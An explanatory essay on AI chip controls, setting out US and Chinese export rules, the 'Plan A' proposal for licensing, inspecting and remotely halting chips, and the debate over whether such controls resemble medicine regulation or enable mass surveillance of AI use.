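# AI chip controls: ordinary product regulation or a route to mass surveillance?

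## AI chips, the controls on them and the plan in dispute

AI chip controls are rules on who may make, buy, hold and use the processors that companies need to build and run advanced AI models. Some are already in force, such as the US export controls that require a government licence to send the most powerful American AI chips to certain countries. Others are only proposed. The most far-reaching proposal, Plan A, appeared in July 2026. It would have the United States and China license chip factories, audit each other's data centres and eventually hold the means to shut down each other's chips. Supporters say that states already regulate medicines and food in much the same way, while critics say that such a system would let governments watch everything people do with AI. Much of the dispute is about what a particular control lets officials find out, and about whom.

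### The chips and the companies that make them

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of AI. It descends from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers designed to draw images on screens and AI researchers adopted between about 2010 and 2012. AI chips are used for training, which is the computation that creates or improves a model, and for inference, which is running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. In the field, "compute" means the amount of calculation that a set of chips can do or has done.

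A phone also contains a processor, and it can run small AI models. An AI chip does far more operations per second, has more memory and moves data in and out of that memory faster. It also exchanges data with neighbouring chips at very high speed, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working as one machine. The graphics cards in gaming computers are more like AI chips, but they perform worse when many are linked for training. Price is a rough guide to the difference. Nvidia's H100, the best-known AI chip, costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post defending Plan A on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A device that costs less than that cannot contain one. The H100 dates from 2023 and is no longer the newest model, but analysts still state the capacity of other chips in "H100-equivalents". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank,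 reported that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, because demand has grown faster than efficiency.

The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Its hardware cost $7 billion and it drew 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. Yet *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

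Very few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre GPUs, according to market figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. Broadcom designs Google's AI chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Most of these companies own no factory for advanced chips and send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In 2020, TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Intel in the United States and SMIC in China also have plants that can make AI chips. TSMC depends on machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds them. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars, so a rival cannot appear quickly. The supply of chips cannot grow quickly either. CNAS found that company leaders who want more compute repeatedly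 name the world's capacity to manufacture AI chips as the obstacle.

### Why regulators look to chips

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argued that four properties make compute a convenient point for regulation.

Compute is detectable because training the most capable models takes thousands of chips in a large building with a heavy power supply. It is excludable because a government can keep a physical object out of someone's hands, whereas anyone can copy a file. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up or measure their performance. Its supply chain is concentrated, so a regulator has to deal with only a handful of firms. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties. The other inputs to AI do worse. Data and algorithms rate "low" on detectability, and human talent is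 hard to measure and is protected by civil liberties.

Most industries face rules mainly on harmful uses of a finished product. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating AI earlier because a finished model needs much less compute to run than to train. Someone who has stolen or downloaded a model can run it on equipment too modest for any regulator to find, whereas training is large enough to detect. The argument is strong for the biggest models but, as they concede, weak for small specialised ones. It also weakens with time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the hardware needed for a given level of ability each year.

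The same paper contains an early statement of the case against, warning that "naïve or poorly scoped" compute governance carries significant risks to privacy and the economy, and a risk of centralising power. A register of who owns which chips and what they do with them would attract thieves and spies. Hackers might seize a remote off-switch. Companies might turn a licensing authority against their competitors, and governments have used centralised power to suppress dissent before. The paper recommends leaving consumer-scale computing and non-AI chips out of the rules, building privacy protection into the remaining checks, periodically reviewing which chips the rules cover, and attaching legal safeguards to every control. Its authors disagreed about which controls, if any, would be desirable. They think the general approach is promising, so their worries are hard to attribute to hostility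 or to ignorance of the technology.

### Six kinds of control

"Chip control" can mean anything from a form that a factory fills in to a foreign government's ability to switch chips off remotely. The list below runs from least to most intrusive.

1. Licensing of makers and buyers. An authority learns which companies produce AI chips and which ones own them, and it can refuse a sale. Export controls do this at the border. Licensing at home would extend it to the factory gate and to domestic customers.

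2. Customer records. A know-your-customer rule obliges the seller to establish who the buyer is and to keep records of it, so an authority can trace a shipment to a named company. A US rule of January 2026 already demands this for some exports. The limits are plain from IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: searching corporate filings works well for screening a purchaser before the chips leave, but it cannot show what happens to them afterwards.

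3. Location verification. An authority learns whether a chip is where its licence says it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do it. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and set up cameras to make sure that none leave, or the chip can report from a distance by attestation, a signed statement, produced by the hardware, of which device and software are running. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress, concerns this kind of control.

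4. Data centre inspection. Inspectors who enter the building learn how many chips it holds, how the operator has connected them and how well it guards them. They can then compare the site with an agreed ceiling on capacity or networking, one of the uses that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) has in view. Inspection needs the host country's consent, unlike the methods by which a state can observe another from outside.

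5. Workload verification. An authority learns whether the chips are running the kind of computation their operator has declared, for instance inference for customers and not the training of a new model. How much more it learns depends on the design. Sastry and colleagues imagine a system that would give the regulator a single bit of information, compliant or not, and nothing else.

6. Remote halting. An outside party can stop a chip from working without setting foot in the building.

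Licences, customer records, location checks and inspections mostly concern who has the hardware, where it is and how much there is. Workload verification concerns the computation itself, which may involve a company's trade secrets or a private person's conversation, so most of the argument about surveillance belongs there. Remote halting need not reveal anything, but it comes last because it gives whoever controls it the power to cut off a service many people depend on.

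How a control is carried out matters as well as what kind it is. People can keep customer records and count chips by hand, but remotely checking a chip's location or halting it requires a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in the chip or server that reports on, limits or proves something about how the hardware is used. Someone might accept every control on the list that relies on people and paper but reject any that must be built into the chip.

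Interest in these methods goes beyond any one plan. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers to the United Nations called compute one of the most promising areas for checking what AI developers do. One reason they gave is that current techniques for understanding the inside of a model are too weak to verify much about it directly.

### Plan A

Plan A is a proposal for what governments should do, and is not law in any country. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The group's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the group thinks it unlikely to happen. Friedman's critical review, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says individual authors give it a 3 to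 15 per cent chance. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the figure at 5 to 20 per cent for "Plan A (or something like it)".

The scenario begins in 2028 or 2029, when an American president offers China a deal. Both countries would ban runaway AI research, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from around 2030 to around 2040. Neither government trusts the other, so the chip rules are meant to let each check that its rival is not cheating.

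The plan's controls start at the factory. Every plant that makes AI chips would register with its government, accept inspections and ship only to licensed customers. *Introducing Plan A*, another Astral Codex Ten post, whose writer contributed some text to the plan but was not a co-author, calls this part easy because the few relevant firms are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. American and Chinese auditors would take part in the checks.

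Buyers such as Google would also register and submit to inspections, and they would need government permission before reselling any chips.

Data centres that house the chips would also have to register, and to pass inspection they would have to be very secure against cyber-attack. All chips, old and new, would end up in these data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites", and each side could send auditors to examine them. The plan therefore requires finding the chips that companies have already bought. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of them. Most are in data centres that would be hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity, and investigators would trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Kokotajlo gave a similar figure for a slightly different quantity when he told 80,000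 Hours that about 99 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres that belong to big companies.

These are the planners' own estimates, and the part based on sales records is less reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A record of a sale to a middleman doesn't show where those chips went. Many may be in big Chinese data centres that Beijing would declare under a deal, so they would not necessarily stay hidden. Still, the wide range shows how little outsiders know about hardware once it leaves official channels. *Introducing Plan A* also applies the 98.5 per cent figure to China's chips alone, which is a more demanding claim than applying it to the world's chips if most of the untraceable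 ones are in China.

The plan allows for some chips going unaccounted for. It includes a scenario in which the Chinese government gathers smuggled chips in a secret site beneath a hydroelectric station. By the plan's calculation, a project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan aims for the deal to achieve its purpose within about that time.

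Data centres that train AI would also have to enter information about their work in a public database and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the entries as "basic information", such as the size of training runs. Kokotajlo describes a much wider duty, under which training centres would publish logs of their activity as it happens, including model designs and training methods, so that anyone could read them, including rival companies and foreign governments. This would deliberately expose AI developers far more than a factory inspection would. But in Kokotajlo's account, centres that serve customers would operate much as they do today, with privacy for users. The plan also calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, a policy of not storing users' prompts or the model's answers.

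Either government would eventually be able to halt the chips. According to the plan, the technology may not be ready in time, and cruder kill switches would have to be used until it is. Kokotajlo limits the idea to data centres built after the deal. If the agreement collapsed, both sides could destroy the new data centres and return to roughly where they started, instead of continuing the race with several times the compute. An alternative or supplement in the plan is to build on foreign soil, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them with less danger of war.

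After 2030, the two countries would stop companies from training new open-weight models. These are models whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run them, and nobody can recall them or add safeguards that users can't remove. The ban would not cover existing open-weight models, and officials would not search private computers for them. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models, which would let any firm with as much compute build something comparable. The planners expect about ten companies in three to six countries to have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035. The blogger who wrote the two posts supports the plan but is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban and drop the duty to publish.

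Plan A thus uses all six kinds of control and adds a ban on one way of releasing AI. It does not restrict today's phones and laptops, but it has a provision in case global production of consumer devices grows much larger. According to the estimate in the 80,000 Hours summary, the first generation of monitoring equipment would cost several billion dollars and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

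Much of that equipment does not exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that it is one to two years away. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment is less optimistic, with many essential systems still missing and core work on physical inspection, report integrity and large-scale monitoring either behind schedule or not yet begun. One to two years may be a fair estimate for a working device, but it looks optimistic for a system that two hostile governments would trust with their most valuable industry.

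The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A explains at length how governments would see all use of compute and how each could destroy the other's, but contains almost nothing on how they would make decisions together. Kokotajlo replies that there would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other countries. They would settle disagreements by bargaining, with the destruction of compute as a costly last resort.

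## The case that chip controls are ordinary product regulation

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, is the fullest reply to the charge of surveillance. Critics had called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Alexander begins with a story, which he admits he can't trace, about a Washington insider. People in Silicon Valley kept telling the insider that only a world dictatorship could enforce some obvious rule, and the insider kept having to answer that the government had regulated eggs or milk that way for fifty years.

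### Alexander's argument

Alexander divides the harm a regulation can do into direct and indirect harm. The direct harm comes from restricting the regulated thing itself. If a government bans cocaine, for example, people who enjoy it can't get it. The indirect harm comes from enforcement, which can enlarge the state's powers or push people into dangerous evasion. For cocaine, the indirect harm included no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches, sniffer dogs at airports and the Mexican cartels. Alexander argues that people who warn of a surveillance state presumably mean the indirect harm, so they have to explain why paperwork for chip factories and cloud companies would have worse side effects than paperwork for other industries.

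Alexander expects the direct cost to be chips that are perhaps a few per cent more expensive, though he says he doesn't know. He sets this against the general fall in prices, which he puts at 30 per cent a year for a given amount of computing and 98 per cent a year for a given amount of AI output. CNAS reported that the cost of renting an H100 has risen, so falling prices would not necessarily offset a surcharge, but a few per cent is small either way. His direct cost leaves out the ceiling on compute that every AI company would work under in Plan A, presumably because slowing AI down is the purpose of the deal. A developer that wanted to exceed the ceiling would lose far more than a few per cent, and so would its customers if the resulting AI had been safe and useful.

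For the indirect cost, Alexander compares chips to controlled medicines such as the sedative Xanax and the stimulant Adderall. Their manufacturers register with the government and submit to inspections. Pharmacies do too, and they must also show that they are secure against theft and record each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. Doctors and patients find the system maddening. They fill in forms, argue with pharmacists, miss prescriptions and sometimes face severe shortages. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and the rules don't affect most people. Alexander says chips should be even easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them.

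From this he draws a starting estimate that Plan A would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying it is to work in. A footnote gives the three guesses behind the estimate. Alexander's own was a move from the 40th percentile to the 75th. A chip expert he consulted guessed the 20th to the 95th, and he got the 60th to the 97th from Claude Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic. The three average to a move from the 40th to the 89th. Alexander's headline estimate therefore implies a heavier burden on the industry than his own guess does. These figures are all guesswork, and those for where the industry stands today differ by 40 points.

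Annoyance is also the wrong measure for this dispute. Banking must rank near the top on it, and much of the annoyance comes from reporting on customers. Alexander himself says his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian, and he calls this arrangement a "surveillance state". So an industry can be under quite ordinary regulation and still watch the public on the government's behalf. Whether chip rules would do so depends on which records they create, not on the industry's percentile.

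Alexander concedes that the controls would reduce freedom in three ways, and he calls these losses "substantial". First, the chip industry would carry a heavier burden. Second, consumer hardware would be taxed temporarily, but only if production of phones and computers grew explosively. The tax would hold demand at about its 2034 level until manufacturers could redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Third, there would be no new open-weight models. He suspects that companies may stop releasing these anyway, because the latest ones cost over $100 million to train and few firms would give away a 2030 model that had cost $10 billion.

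He lists remote halting among the plan's chip rules but leaves it out of his list of costs. Letting a foreign government stop American data centres would be a loss of freedom of some kind, and the regulation of medicine or milk involves no similar power.

Some readers may think the risks of AI are too uncertain to justify even these costs. He replies that nobody expects governments to adopt the plan until the danger is clearer, and that until then they need to take only cheap, reversible steps. He adds that doing nothing is also dangerous, because the current race could end with one company, or that company and its government, holding most of the world's power.

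### Controlled medicines in practice

The real American system is stricter than Alexander's sketch. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the government sorts drugs into five schedules by medical use and potential for abuse. Manufacturers, wholesalers, pharmacies and prescribers all register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can inspect their premises and records. The DEA also sets a national production quota each year for the drugs in the two strictest schedules and divides it among the manufacturers. Manufacturers and wholesalers report their sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to the DEA, and pharmacies report each prescription they fill to a database run by the state.

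Much of this carries over to chips. The DEA has around two million registrants, most of them doctors and other prescribers, and a chip authority would have far fewer. Businesses keep nearly all the records, and many would keep sales ledgers and stock counts even if no law required them to. An official can learn how much Adderall a factory made without entering anyone's home, and could learn how many chips TSMC made the same way.

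The price of Xanax is a favourable example, though, because Xanax is in Schedule IV, where no quota applies. Adderall, which is in Schedule II and subject to a quota, ran short from October 2022. The quota may not have been the main cause. The DEA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in August 2023 that manufacturers had sold only about 70 per cent of the amphetamine they were allowed to make. Still, Plan A's ceiling on compute is much more like a quota than a registration form, so Adderall is the better guide to what users of a capped product might experience. Alexander's evidence that the rules don't slow innovation is even weaker, since he jokes that many recent drug approvals were trivial modifications of existing stimulants.

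The patient databases are the least reassuring part of the comparison. Every state has one. Each entry lists a named person's drug, dose and prescriber, which may reveal an anxiety disorder, an addiction or chronic pain. Police can also obtain entries, under terms that vary by state and that courts have had to rule on. An equivalent system for AI would log who asked a chatbot for what. Plan A contains no such log and calls for zero data retention in consumer AI, so as written it would record less about the final user than the medicine rules do. But calling chip controls ordinary regulation offers little comfort to people who fear surveillance, because the ordinary regulation of medicines includes files on millions of patients.

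The history of those databases also suggests how chip controls could expand. During the opioid epidemic, the DEA was already receiving sales reports from manufacturers and wholesalers. The Washington Post, which won access to the data in 2019, counted 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills shipped between 2006 and 2012. The sales reports had not stopped the diversion of pills, and states responded in part by expanding the patient databases and requiring doctors to check them. Chip records could fail in the same way, since smugglers have already moved many chips into China. The authorities would then be under pressure to look also at who rents the chips.

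Alexander also uses cocaine as his example of a ban with terrible side effects and Xanax as his example of regulation with hardly any, yet the DEA enforces the same law, the Controlled Substances Act, for both. The side effects differ because of the market. Millions of people wanted cocaine, and small groups could make and carry it, so the police searched cars, pockets and homes. Very few organisations want ten thousand H100s, and no small group can make one. People do smuggle chips, but investigators can catch them mostly through customs checks and company accounts. This is a good reason to expect chip enforcement to resemble Xanax regulation, provided the rules cover only costly hardware that few people want at home.

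The comparison is weakest on what the product is for. A medicine has a few known uses and a doctor vouches for each patient, whereas a chip runs whatever calculation its operator gives it, and the operator can change the calculation from one hour to the next. Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten made this point, and one called AI chips "omni-use". Another predicted a cycle in which regulators set a performance threshold, chipmakers design a product just below it, that product becomes the cheapest way to train AI, and the regulators widen the rule until it covers nearly every computer. A defender answered that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time. The FDA, for example, objects to an average of four rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but tolerates three. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the line would be arbitrary, but it doesn't address the cycle, because apple butter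 producers have no financial incentive to get as close to the limit as they can.

### Nuclear material

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, instead compares advanced chips to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, which states controlled to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Under his proposal in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), only authorised computing providers could buy the chips in large numbers, and only licensed companies could use enough of them to train the most capable models. He points out that 32 countries run nuclear power plants while only nine have nuclear weapons, so tight control of a material need not prevent its peaceful use.

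Plan A depends on inspectors who answer to more than one government. Nuclear safeguards have such inspectors and medicine rules don't, so in that respect Scharre's comparison is closer than Alexander's. But it gives weaker support to the claim that chip controls are ordinary product regulation. Enriching uranium is a heavy industrial process with no household version, as one of Alexander's readers objected, while an AI chip is related to the graphics card in a gaming computer. Few people would call the nuclear regime ordinary product regulation. If it is the nearest model for the dealings between America and China, the medicine comparison covers only what each country would do at home.

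### US export controls since 2022

The United States has regulated AI chips since October 2022, but only when they go abroad. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began requiring licences to send the most powerful chips to China. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then released two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips.

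BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by lowering a chip's connection speed. The new limits even covered one gaming card, the RTX 4090. The cycle that Alexander's reader predicted has therefore already happened once. But BIS did not go on to require licenses for everything that contains a processor, and later rules have both tightened and loosened the controls.

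The broadest rule was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set licensing tiers for chip exports to the whole world and controlled the export of some models' trained parameters. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the whole period as one of expansion "in fits and starts".

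### The January 2026 rule

Alexander lists five chip controls and says the Trump administration "quietly enacted all of them" in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, six months before Plan A appeared. He argues that people who didn't find those controls dystopian have no reason to find Plan A dystopian.

The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), mainly loosened the controls. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China or Macau. It now decides case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in a statement that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry.

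To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits. BIS still presumes it will refuse license applications for faster chips, for re-exports to China from third countries, and for sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China.

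Alexander's five controls follow the text closely in some places and loosely in others.

| Alexander's description | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers must get bank-style identity checks from their customers | The exporter confirms that the sale is not for military or weapons use and involves no barred party |
| Chipmakers must prove that customers check their own customers | The exporter sends BIS a description of how the buyer keeps barred parties from using the chips remotely |
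| Customers must not disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the US government | If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter verifies that weights will not go to users whom the licence application has not disclosed, or without BIS's authorisation |
| Chipmakers must certify the physical security of their customers' customers | The exporter describes the physical security of the final recipient |
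| A third-party laboratory must test all chips | An independent US laboratory reviews every shipment and may test a representative sample |

He leaves out the condition closest to surveillance. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. For a Chinese cloud company, that could mean handing much of its customer list to the US government. The list shows who rents the chips, but the rule doesn't require disclosure of their data.

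Other conditions protect American supply and don't affect privacy. For each chip model, the total computing performance an exporter ships to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, and the exports must not delay American orders. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated the extra form-filling at 28.3 hours for the whole industry. That estimate is hard to believe, because each application has to document the buyer's security, its customer checks and its cloud users. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) noted that Washington also raised tariffs at the same time on chips at the same performance thresholds. The direct cost therefore included tariffs as well as paperwork.

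The January rule does not cover sales inside the United States. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, explains that BIS has authority over exports, and that a sale to a company operating in America is not an export even if the company has a foreign parent. The only information the rule requires about American buyers is the total number of units the exporter has shipped to them. Plan A would register those buyers by name and inspect them.

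Alexander is therefore right that the US government already demands customer checks, security descriptions and laboratory tests for some AI chips, and that hardly anyone protested. But these conditions apply to foreign sales that BIS would previously have refused, and an American company can buy the same H200 without meeting any of them. The checks also fell on companies in China, which may explain the silence he complains about. He partly acknowledges this context later in the post, where he calls the rules part of a "dumb idea" to sell certain chips to China.

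### The November 2026 rule

His claim has become stronger since he made it. BIS had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could legally use one in someone else's data centre. Tan gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 in Japan.

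BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that opening. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, which is roughly 760 H100s by Nvidia's published performance figures. An overseas data centre that starts serving such companies above the threshold after the sale must get a licence then.

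Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must also investigate who their customers are, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted, though companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. BIS said in a press release (2026) that its purpose is to stop buyers from getting round the limits on physical shipments by renting.

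One would expect this movement down the chain from the opioid case. Washington controlled the chips, customers turned to renting them, and the checks moved on to the renters. One exemption also requires knowledge of the customer's work. No licence is needed for computing that runs commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media. To rely on this exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. Six months earlier, Tan had foreseen that rules based on the content of the work would leave cloud companies to tell harmless uses from dangerous ones. He notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, although they have the technical means to do so.

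The November rule still applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover an American company's data centre in America. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives when Tan wrote in May, would define remote access as an export and extend BIS's power to cloud services based in the United States.

### China's draft controls

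China published its own draft export controls on October 16, 2026, covering 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The restricted group includes methods for designing AI chips with stacked or closely packed components. The banned group includes the technologies behind models trained on sensitive national data. A ministry spokesperson called the revision a regular part of managing technology trade, and Alexander defends Plan A in much the same way.

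The draft is aimed more at know-how than at hardware. Chips and computing clusters appear only on the restricted list, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. Exporting a model's core technology would require permission if the model used at least 10^26 calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. An inspector could check the calculations against a company's records. The top-ten ranking is a much looser standard, because a competitor's new release can change which models qualify.

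Under China's draft rules, foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. The rules would cover Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 but mostly not the larger open models from its rivals. The public had until November 15 to comment, but exporters had to start registering certain technology transfers on the day the draft appeared. The controls apply to technology leaving China, as the American ones apply to chips leaving the United States, and they would not give Beijing the register of domestic chip owners that Plan A needs.

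## The case that chip controls lead to mass surveillance

The surveillance objection is older than Plan A. In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, titled one section of a post "No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State". A reader replied by quoting a tweet from someone who works on AI policy and who saw no plausible solution for a world with human-level AI that avoided both global surveillance and globally centralised power. The reader wrote that anyone who read the tweet could be forgiven for thinking of a global surveillance state.

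Mowshowitz had cited a paper by the researcher Yonadav Shavit as evidence that regulators could monitor large training runs without compromising anyone's privacy. The reader replied that Shavit offered only a high-level design and a list of open problems. Shavit wrote that if those problems proved unsolvable, designers would have to change the system or promise less. The reader also doubted that a government would choose the most private design even if it worked, and thought people should judge the idea by the version they would probably get. Researchers were learning to train models on machines linked over the internet. If they succeeded, monitoring data centres would no longer be enough, and the reader expected the monitoring to become more invasive.

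Export controls have since expanded in a milder way. When Chinese companies began renting the chips they could not buy, Washington extended its checks to the renters. Those checks mostly concern who the customer is rather than what the customer writes.

The reader's last argument was about power more than privacy. If AI systems come to do much of the thinking that matters, so that nobody can act effectively without them, a government that controls the computing could decide which systems may exist above a certain level of intelligence. It would have "the machinery it needs to prohibit minds it dislikes". The reader accepted that this might be necessary to reduce some other danger, but wanted supporters to be honest about it.

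Engineers have since described such machinery. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, sets out a design that relies on network taps to collect evidence of what a data centre is doing. The design is meant to serve many purposes, such as letting an inspector tell training from inference or make sure that operators run only whitelisted models for uses that are not blacklisted. The obvious reason for a whitelist is to keep dangerous models out of use, but the equipment would work equally well with a list that a government had drawn up to exclude models whose answers it disliked.

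### Inference as the place where everything happens

Plan A gave critics something much more specific to argue against. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay posted in July 2026, gives the most developed version of the surveillance argument. Its author accepts the planners' forecast of how important AI will become and uses it to argue against their plan.

According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the plan, the planners' economic model has AIs and robots doing about 20 per cent of all labour by value in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035. Hamamoto describes a future in which a business owner would get advice from an AI, an engineer would design products with one, and a candidate for office would plan the campaign with one. Both the forecast and these examples are inferences.

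Under Plan A, nearly all inference would run in data centres that governments can inspect. The essay's author says that optical taps, which copy the signals passing through a building's fibre-optic cables, would give government monitors the traffic as plaintext, which anyone can read without a key. It would then be technically trivial for a government to read almost anything people did with AI. The author compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer, and asks whether oversight so universal has ever been justified.

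A commenter objected that the US government can already, in theory, access conversations with closed models, and with open ones that run on Amazon's servers. Another replied that the government must now go through the company, which it can compel to hand over recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect that they contain evidence of wrongdoing. An official without such a reason would have to lie to get them. Taps in the building would remove that obstacle if officials controlled what the taps copied. This reply seems sound, because a company's lawyers can contest a demand, and the company may never have kept the record that officials want.

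Cheap AI makes the worry more serious. Intercepting everyone's messages used to have limited value because people had to read them. A government with access to the traffic of a whole economy could now have AI systems sort through it, and the cost of doing so falls every year.

Still, the essay too readily assumes that officials could read whatever a tap can copy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design would evaluate a random sample of records on computers cut off from any network, so inspectors might receive a verdict without seeing the text. Hamamoto also reports that Plan A's stated principle is that inference should stay private. That principle and the essay's account may both be accurate, since the monitoring equipment would have access to users' conversations even though nobody would publish them.

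### How much could go unrecorded

According to the July essay, the plan limits how much of the world's compute may run under each data retention rule. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with zero retention. Another 100 million could run with "probabilistic" zero retention, and 100 billion with no such protection. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander offers the plan's zero retention as reassurance but doesn't mention any limit on it.

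The first limit is one millionth of the third, and the second is one thousandth of the third. How much this matters depends on how much compute the world has. According to figures Hamamoto takes from the plan, 0.001 per cent of the world's AI compute would be about 2,800 H100-equivalents in 2029, which implies a total of about 280 million. The total would be 60 billion by 2034.

| Retention rule | Limit (H100-equivalents) | Share of the largest limit | Share of world compute, 2029 | Share of world compute, 2034 |
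|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 0.0002% |
| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% | 36% | 0.17% |
| No zero retention | 100 billion | 100% | More than the total | More than the total |

The world would therefore not reach the largest limit even by 2034, and comparing the other limits with it makes them look smaller than they would be in the plan's early years. In 2029 the two protected categories together could cover more than a third of all compute. Unless governments raised the limits, the share they could cover would fall to less than 0.2 per cent by 2034, while people came to rely on AI for more of their lives.

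The strictest category amounts to one H100 for every 80,000 people on Earth, or about half of xAI's Colossus in total. According to the essay, only "comparatively stupid" AIs could run in it. Someone who wanted a very capable model's advice on an illness or a divorce would have to accept weaker protection. The middle category is much larger, with one H100 for every 80 people.

However, the 0.17 per cent is a share of compute, and the unrecorded share of what people tell AI could be far larger. In the planners' economy, much of the computing would drive robots and run long jobs for companies, and a personal question takes very little by comparison. The essay's author does not allow for this when moving from "the vast majority" of compute to everything that matters on Earth.

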